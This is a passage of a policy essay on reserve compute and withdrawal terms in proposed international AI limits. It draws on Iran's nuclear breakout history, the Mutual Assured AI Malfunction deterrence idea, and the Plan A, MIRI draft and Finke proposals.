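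| 2023 | A Pentagon official puts breakout time at about 12 days |
| June 2025 | Iran has about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, by the IAEA's estimate |

Iran announced most of these steps in advance and described them as reversible, as a government would if it were using its reserve to bargain. The reserve helped Iran win sanctions relief in 2015, when Iran had capacity to trade away. After 2018 it brought the Americans back to talks but never restored the deal. Volpe's "sweet spot" may partly explain this mixed record, because a country days from having bomb material struggles to convince others that it will stop.

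On June 13, 2025, two days before another scheduled round of talks, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed a number of its nuclear scientists. American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon, so the attacks were aimed at its capacity to build one, including the people with the expertise. Israel argued that Iran was too close to a bomb for it to wait.

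An early American assessment put the setback at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the 440 kilograms were. The attacks damaged the reserve and ended much of the monitoring that had let outsiders estimate breakout time. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a wider campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

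Nobody bombed the smaller, closely inspected reserve that Iran had between 2016 and 2018. This fits the view that a reserve is more likely to be attacked when it is large, quick to use and hard to inspect. But the comparison is weak, because by 2025 Iran and Israel had already exchanged direct attacks, and Iran's allies and air defenses were much weaker. Unlike the United States and China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

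### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose basing deterrence between AI powers on such attacks. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bid for AI dominance would expect rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and by open attack if that failed. They think this is already the default, since rivals would fear a superintelligence whether or not its maker controlled it. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

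MAIM would give a country that stayed in an AI limit an alternative to resuming development when its rival left. It could threaten to stop the rival's project instead of racing it, which may suit a government that thinks the technology too dangerous to build. Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on an agreed halt, because they expect states to break one that lacks verification and the threat of force. But they want the threat of sabotage to push states toward inspections, which would also protect data centers that only serve consumers. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

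The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) conflicts with the idea of a protected reserve. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay vulnerable, and suggest formal understandings against fortifying them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear attack. A reserve that could survive an attack would reassure its owner but weaken MAIM, while a vulnerable reserve would be another target.

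Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, which Delaney considers about 70 percent likely. The second is that, if so, China will act and delay the American project by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Together, these estimates give the prediction about a 25 percent chance of being right (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

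Several of the objections Delaney collects would apply to any response to an AI exit. Progress in AI is gradual, so there may be no clear moment to act, and the leader can advance in steps too small to provoke a response. China might also expect to catch up, or fear retaliation. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, and that a state could start with limited measures and leave room to negotiate.

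A binding limit would remove some of that vagueness. A training run above 10^24 operations is a much clearer trigger than a rival's general progress, if someone can detect it. Idle chips that don't breach the limit would remain ambiguous, and under MAIM a wrong guess about them could lead to an attack. Delaney argues that the arrangement's stability depends on verification, because without it each side is under pressure to defect first.

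### How much time strikes would buy

Deterrence by sabotage also requires that sabotage work. In one quantitative model of physical attacks on AI computing, which uses the AI Futures Project's assumptions about software progress, the attacks delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the year before a country would otherwise have reached superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. Even a one-time loss of 90 percent of a country's compute made little difference, because so many new chips were on the way.

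If a country's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, and an attack destroys 90 percent of its stock but not its planned production, new chips replace the loss in about six and a half months. A year after the attack, the country has 2.4 times its original stock instead of 3.3 times, which puts it about three months behind schedule. After two years, it is less than a month behind.

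The victim's government could also redirect surviving compute to its leading laboratory. In the model, giving that laboratory 90 percent of the surviving compute nearly canceled the effect of a fairly large attack. After a smaller attack, the laboratory could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The attacker would then have sped up the project it feared, and lost diplomatic standing and the advantage of surprise.

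These results assume that the victim keeps racing whatever the consequences. Investors might refuse to pay for new data centers after an attack, which would lengthen the delay. The model also covers only attacks on computing and its supply chain, and its figures depend on whether AI will speed up its own development, which is uncertain.

It also describes an open race, in which chip production keeps growing. Under an AI limit that capped production, a destroyed reserve would take much longer to replace. If A lost 90,000 of its 100,000 stored H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take it about 289 days instead of 29. A reserve could therefore be a more rewarding target under a limit than the same chips would be in a race.

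The model also implies that attacks gain the most time when they come early, before a country has installed the computing it needs, which is when there is the least evidence of what it intends to do with that computing. A government that relied on strikes to enforce an AI limit would have a reason to act on suspicion, and a hall of idle chips would be grounds for suspicion.

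## Reserve capacity in proposed AI agreements

A stockpile of idle chips may invite an attack, but a state without one may be helpless if a rival leaves the agreement. Several published proposals for AI limits address this problem. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have each country store an agreed number of chips and build its newer ones where the rival can destroy them. The MIRI draft would take away a departing state's chips before it leaves. Some readers of Plan A would dismantle the AI chip industry so that nobody has much of a reserve. Lennart Finke would rely on four months' notice of withdrawal.

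No government has adopted any of these proposals. The times for Plan A in this table assume that the agreement breaks down in 2040 and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research, would have taken a year on the American chips of 2030.

| Proposal | What a departing state keeps | What the others keep | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, if rivals destroy each other's newer chips | Its stored chips | Their stored chips | About a year |
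| Plan A, if they do not | Everything | Everything | About a day |
| MIRI draft, if the departing state cooperates | Staff, know-how and small clusters | Everything, still under the limits | 12 months' notice, then probably years |
| MIRI draft, if it refuses | Whatever it can defend | Everything | Hours to months, depending on the forbidden capability |
| Dismantled chip industry | Staff, know-how and any hidden chips | The same | Perhaps a decade or more |
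| Finke's notice period | Everything | Everything | Four months |

### Cold storage and compute destruction

Plan A divides each country's chips into two stocks. The first is kept in cold storage and has about as much computing capacity as the country had before the deal. The rival has no agreed means of destroying it. The second is everything built later, which by 2040 would be nearly all the world's computing capacity. The plan deliberately makes the second stock easy to destroy, under an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also relies on threats against data centers, but it leaves each state to find its own way to sabotage them.

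Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, described two methods to 80,000 Hours. Engineers could design new American and Chinese chips to work only while they keep receiving a code from the other country, so either country could stop the other's chips by withholding its code. Politicians might suspect that someone could hack this mechanism, so the second method relies on location. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could seize the American sites, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips first.

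Kokotajlo would use both methods. He wants destruction to be expensive but fairly bloodless, because Chinese missiles landing on data centers outside Washington could start a world war. He would also place the sites close to the rival. If they were far away, their owner might try to defend them, or the rival might not bother to attack. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree. Kokotajlo isn't committed to those two countries, but he thinks some country would accept in return for money and influence over AI.

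In the scenario, compute in use is divided more evenly between the United States and China than compute in cold storage. The United States has 35 percent of the compute in use in 2040 and China has 20 percent, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. Cold storage keeps the shares from before the deal, 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China, a ratio of 10 to 1. The next table sets the world's stock in 2030 at 100 units and assumes that cold storage holds the same amount. It also uses the 10,000-fold growth by 2040 that Davidson derived from the scenario.

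| | In use in 2040 | In cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 350,000 | 80 |
| China | 200,000 | 8 |
| Other countries | 450,000 | 12 |
| American units for each Chinese unit | 1.75 | 10 |

If both sides carried out the destruction, the United States would be left with 1/4,375 of the compute it had been using, and China with 1/25,000. By the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, the explosion would then take the United States a year instead of 25 hours, and China five years instead of 37 hours. Destruction would therefore delay the explosion by most of a year and give the United States a four-year lead. Both countries would probably be faster than this in practice, since they would have learned better methods during the deal.

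Cold storage could also contain chips with one AI model built into the hardware. These chips can run that model but cannot train another. A country could use them to keep basic services going after a breakdown, and its rival would have less to fear from them than from ordinary chips. They would be safe only if the built-in model were poor at AI research.

### The chance of a breakdown

The AI Futures Project's supplement "Deal Decline" puts the chance that the agreement breaks down or declines seriously within ten years at about 50 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the figure as roughly 48 percent. The difference is not meaningful, because the estimate is one team member's judgment about a kind of agreement that nobody has tried. The estimate still implies that the plan's own designers think the fallback is about as likely to be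 needed as not.

If the risk were the same every year, a 48 percent chance of failure over ten years would mean about 6 percent a year, or 18 percent within three years and 28 percent within five. Early failures would be less dangerous because the newer stock would still be fairly small.

The estimate also includes serious decline short of collapse, and destroying compute is a poor response to that. Inspectors might wait a little longer for access each year, and regulators might grant one disputed exemption after another. No single step would justify wrecking a large part of two economies, but after a few years the monitoring might be too weak to show whether either side had started something forbidden.

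### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

Tom Davidson of Forethought raised three objections to compute destruction, about detecting a violation, acting fast enough and being willing to act at all. Each is more serious if an intelligence explosion takes a day rather than a year.

If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it were only half finished, the violator could copy its new model weights and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centers. It could then run them on the chips that both sides keep in cold storage as a reserve. Davidson also expects violators to set millions of AI systems searching for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. AI companies could train their models to refuse this work, but the engineers who maintain the equipment need to look for the same weaknesses.

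Kokotajlo proposes total research transparency. Under Plan A, data centers that do AI research would publish live logs of their activity for anyone to read, including rival companies and foreign governments. Monthly audits would leave a company nearly a month between visits to misbehave, and the auditors might not recognize dangerous research labeled as safety work. Competitors would have the expertise to recognize it and a motive to object.

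This is a good answer for violations that show up in the logs, but a less convincing one if the violator has tampered with them. A gap in the logs would be a warning, but governments would have to decide in advance how long a gap justifies destroying the chips. If an intelligence explosion takes 25 hours, they could hardly wait a day to find out whether a failed cable had caused the gap.

Destruction also has to be quick, because a violator might disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips beforehand and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests keeping the American military out of the whole region around the American data centers, and applying the same rule to other countries. Kokotajlo didn't discuss the timing directly in the interview. Using both methods would help, because even if a government had hacked its chips, they would still be in Mongolia.

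More parties make this harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would presumably have to be within China's reach and some within America's. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help, so it could not stop China and Europe if they started an intelligence explosion together.

Davidson worries most about whether each side would be willing to punish a violation by destroying the other's compute. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in the nuclear standoff would also discourage this punishment. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own. That loss would be immediate and certain, and China's leaders might by then consider the catastrophe they were trying to prevent unlikely. China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild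 them, or the United States could soon replace what it had lost. By the late 2030s in the scenario, that means destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, with much less at stake.

The reserve ratio makes this problem worse for one side. In an invented example, a government loses 100 points in a catastrophe, 50 if its rival dominates it, and 30 if the two sides destroy each other's newer chips. If it leaves the chips alone, both sides race for about a day, and if they avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of dominating the other. If it destroys them, the risk of catastrophe falls to 10 percent, and the chance of being dominated depends on which side has the larger reserve.

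| Who has to respond | Chance that the rival dominates after the destruction | It destroys the chips if it puts the risk from a day-long race above |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, with ten times China's reserve | 20% | 32% |
| Either side, with equal reserves | 50% | 50% |
| China, with a tenth of the American reserve | 80% | 68% |

With these numbers, China would have to be about twice as frightened as the United States before it broke the deal, so the threat would deter China more than it would deter the United States.

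Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and regards this as desirable, because governments with little to lose would threaten destruction over tariffs. Instead, they would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. In the scenario's example of such a dispute, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators find this alarming, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents argue until both countries ban it.

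Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat could fail. In one case from the 80,000 Hours interview, a new American president favors rapid AI development, and real progress in safety research has convinced some companies that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments are only partly persuaded, but they are unwilling to wreck the world economy over something that will probably turn out fine. The United States then goes ahead despite the threat. Kokotajlo still prefers this to an unregulated race today, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem.

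That comparison is fair for knowledge, but it leaves out the compute that would have accumulated in those years. Kokotajlo called Davidson's alternative, a freeze on new data centers, "very reasonable", though he added that progress in algorithms is harder to undo.

Davidson proposes preventing hesitation by taking the decision away from people. Very reliable AI systems would bomb the data centers as soon as they detected a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could question it.

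False alarms are a particular danger because a violation may be hard to recognize. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, compares this with nuclear war, where radar stations can detect a missile launch. Detecting an AI violation might instead depend on a panel of experts who seldom agree. A government might also trigger the loss of AI chips for reasons unrelated to any violation, for instance because its economy depended less on them and would suffer less. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centers create a temptation to act first in a crisis. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles avoid this problem because they can survive a first strike.

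The critique also faults Plan A for lacking an agreed procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. A fixed limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, would be a simple improvement because each side could more easily see when the other had crossed it.

### Whether China would accept the ratio

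A reserve that restores the situation before the deal would return China to a disadvantage it had spent ten years overcoming. China might accept the 10 to 1 ratio in 2030, when it would only describe what each side already had. But the agreed fallback would look worse to China with each year of its growth. By 2040 China would have more than half as much compute in use as the United States, and it would lose that position if the deal broke down.

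Plan A's reserve would give China one chip for every ten American ones. That is a more unequal ratio than the Washington Naval Treaty's, which allowed Japan three tons for every five American tons. Japan left that treaty after many of its officers came to resent the ratio.

The ratio matters more when compute has a stronger effect on speed. The next table uses the same units as before and the same rule that ten times the compute makes an explosion five times faster. It assumes that both countries start at the same time.

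| American reserve | Chinese reserve | American time | Chinese time | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years |
| 80 | 46 (the ratio of compute in use in 2040) | 1 year | 1.5 years | About 6 months |
| 80 | 80 | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| 8 | 8 | 5 years | 5 years | None |

In the last two rows, the United States and China have equal reserves, but the size of those reserves differs. If the United States accepted a reserve as small as China's, neither side would have a lead and both would have five years to repair the deal. If China's reserve grew to match America's, they would have only one year. The small equal reserves are clearly safer, but the United States would have to give up nine-tenths of its reserve and would probably ask for a great deal in return.

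It isn't obvious that any ratio would satisfy both governments. The roundup *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that a commentator called Yishan thinks China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that fixed American superiority in place. If that is right and Washington insists on staying ahead, there may be no terms that both would sign. Friedman sees the same problem in the plan as a whole, since the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal.

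China may also doubt that it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads the United States in many areas, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and trails by perhaps eight months in AI models. A rising power might not believe that an eight-month gap could be fatal. The author who replied accepted that this would weaken China's reason to sign. But if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement, since the side falling behind usually does.

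Davidson, by contrast, worries that Plan A helps China too much. Research would be public, and Chinese companies would probably reach the frontier of chip technology. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would start the race in a far better position than it has today. Even with only its cold storage, it would have the world's best methods and a large industrial base for building more chips. Davidson wants the plan to do more to preserve the present balance.

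A breakdown of the agreement could ruin either side, depending on whether the chips survive. Negotiators could narrow the difference between these outcomes by adjusting the reserves every year or two in line with the compute in use. China's fallback would then improve as its industry grew, and China would lose less by enforcing the deal. But the guaranteed US lead would shrink on a published schedule, which might tempt the United States to leave early.

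### The MIRI draft's terms of withdrawal

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a party leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording borrowed from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy forbidden AI systems after it leaves. It must either place all its AI chip clusters larger than sixteen H100s and its advanced chip-making machinery under control approved by the agreement's governing council, or make them permanently unusable.

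The drafters say these terms go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's, but neither makes the departing state surrender its industry. A country that complied with the proposed terms would leave with less capacity than the countries that stayed, so leaving could not give it a lead.

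A country that withdrew would still have its researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are essential. The head of one Amazon laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. The draft agreement would have inspectors interview such researchers and track where they work. It also mentions paying them to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. After a withdrawal, the remaining parties would lose much of their access to these researchers, but a few hundred experts without chips or chip factories would take years to build a frontier model.

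A government determined to build superintelligence, however, would not comply. The United States, for example, would have to surrender its data centers on terms acceptable to China, and would find it much easier to expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The 12 months' notice therefore gives warning mainly of departures that are not very dangerous.

The draft's procedures are fast by diplomatic standards, but a defiant state could finish a banned training run before it had to explain itself. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit, in under three days. Inspecting a suspected site also requires consensus on the council, so the United States and China, which would both be members, could each block inspections of their own territory.

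The draft agreement lets any party act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. That party could begin with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centers. The other parties promise in advance not to treat such a measured attack as aggression. The rule still applies to a country that has left the agreement.

Under this design, the countries that stay respond to an exit by stopping the country that left. They don't have to resume AI development or threaten to build something they believe would kill everyone, but they do have to threaten an attack, perhaps on a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

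The MIRI draft still leaves each country with a very large latent reserve until it leaves the agreement, because most AI chips would keep serving customers. MIRI lists stronger measures that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or move important data centers to third countries. These are essentially Plan A's methods, without cold storage as a fallback. Combined with the draft's low training cap, they would be easier to enforce than in Plan A, because a shutdown would cost less in a world that had not spent ten years building new data centers.

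### Dismantling the chip industry

Several readers of Plan A asked why governments that could agree on so much would not remove the means of racing. One proposal was to destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Governments would also destroy the equipment used to build those machines and disperse the engineers. Another reader suggested halting production of new lithography machines, shutting down the old ones, and letting existing chips wear out.

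A departing state would then have to rebuild a chip industry before it could train a large model, which would probably take many years, perhaps a decade or more. Other states would need about as long to rebuild theirs, so the departing state's lead would be no greater than the time the others took to respond. They would have years to negotiate, and a new chip industry would be hard to hide from satellites for that long.

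This also answers one of the main arguments against a long halt. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. That race could restart at once if the chips were still in their data centers, but if the industry were gone, it would have to be rebuilt first, which would take a long time.

The most serious objection concerns secret projects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and the high power consumption of large data centers. The world had about 20 million AI chips in mid-2026, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips. If they were all H100s working together, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten days.

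Under Plan A, the hidden chips would be little cause for concern. Open data centers would grow so much that the hidden 1.5 percent of the 2030 stock would be only about 0.00015 percent of the world's compute by 2040.

Kokotajlo argued to 80,000 Hours that a small hidden project could not keep up with the open ones. Larsen estimates that an intelligence explosion would be about six times slower with a tenth of the compute. If another tenfold cut slowed it by the same factor, a hidden project with 1 percent of the open projects' compute would need about 36 years to make the progress they made in one. Governments could also let the open projects move a little faster if they suspected that a hidden project was gaining on them.

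In a world without a chip industry, the same hidden chips might be the largest stock anywhere. One of the scenario's authors imagined such a world in 2040, where talks on restarting AI research had stalled and a secret project with about 100,000 chips had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient. The project was a few years from automating AI research. A hundredfold gain would make up for having a hundredth of the chips, so the 36 years would shrink to one. When other governments found out, they might need a decade to build a competitor.

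This outcome is far from certain. Hidden chips wear out too, with no factory to replace them, and many algorithmic improvements come from large experiments that a secret project could not run. Governments that discovered such a project could also raid the site instead of trying to catch up. Still, abolishing every reserve is safe only if inspectors can find nearly every chip.

A compromise would be to keep a declared stock just large enough to outmatch any chips inspectors might have missed. If they had missed 300,000 chips, a stock of three million would be ten times as large and, by Larsen's estimate, about six times as fast. That stock would be roughly 15 percent of the chips that existed in mid-2026. This approach gives negotiators a reason to choose a particular size, which the division of chips before a deal does not. Better inspection would allow a smaller reserve. Larsen lists international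 caps on the stock or production of AI chips among the alternatives worth developing in detail.

### Finke's four months of notice

Finke assumes a weaker agreement, in which NATO countries and China cap the compute used in training but cannot switch off one another's chips. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would last five years while a new organization worked out when it would be safe to relax the cap, and the parties could then extend the agreement by two years. A party could withdraw early after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

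The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data center for them. The signatories need to be free of the cap before that country overtakes them. Finke uses the size of a large American data center to estimate the cap. The shortest planned construction time for a site on that scale is 12 months, and the fastest frontier data center so far took about four. If a signatory gives notice on the day construction starts, a four-month notice period ends at about the time the fastest builder would finish.

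The training run itself adds little time, since a gigawatt data center could complete 10^26 operations in about six days. A signatory that wants to start training no later than the outsider therefore has the construction time, minus the notice period, to discover the building site and decide to withdraw.

| Outsider's construction time | Time to discover and decide, with 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
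|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None (2 months too late) | None (10 months too late) |
| 4 months | None | None (8 months too late) |
| 12 months | 8 months | None |

Finke's recommendation works against the fastest builder only if the signatories notice the site and act on the first day. If the builder needs a year, they have eight months to do so. A low cap would leave less time, because an outsider could reach it with a small data center. For example, 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations in three days. They would draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, and an outsider might fit them into an existing building in much less than four months.

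The table also explains why the MIRI draft can require three times as much notice. Its drafters worry about a member that leaves to build superintelligence, and a long notice period delays that member. Finke worries about members who are still bound by the agreement while an outsider catches up, and a long notice period keeps them bound for longer. The MIRI draft deals with this problem by letting members attack the outsider's project, while Finke assumes they have no reliable way to stop it.

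Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 international agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

However, notice can't fully replace a reserve. Finke's cap restricts training but leaves the signatories' data centers running, so they could start a large training run as soon as the notice expired. If they had scrapped their chips, four months would be enough to put up a building at best, and they would have no chips to install in it. The proposal therefore depends on a large reserve of chips, but doesn't have to mention it because the chips are already in use serving customers.

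Finke would include a right to withdraw only because a non-signatory might catch up. If every country capable of developing frontier AI had signed, Finke would omit the clause, citing the disputes over withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A party could still leave unlawfully, as governments have done before, but the other parties would not be guaranteed advance notice.
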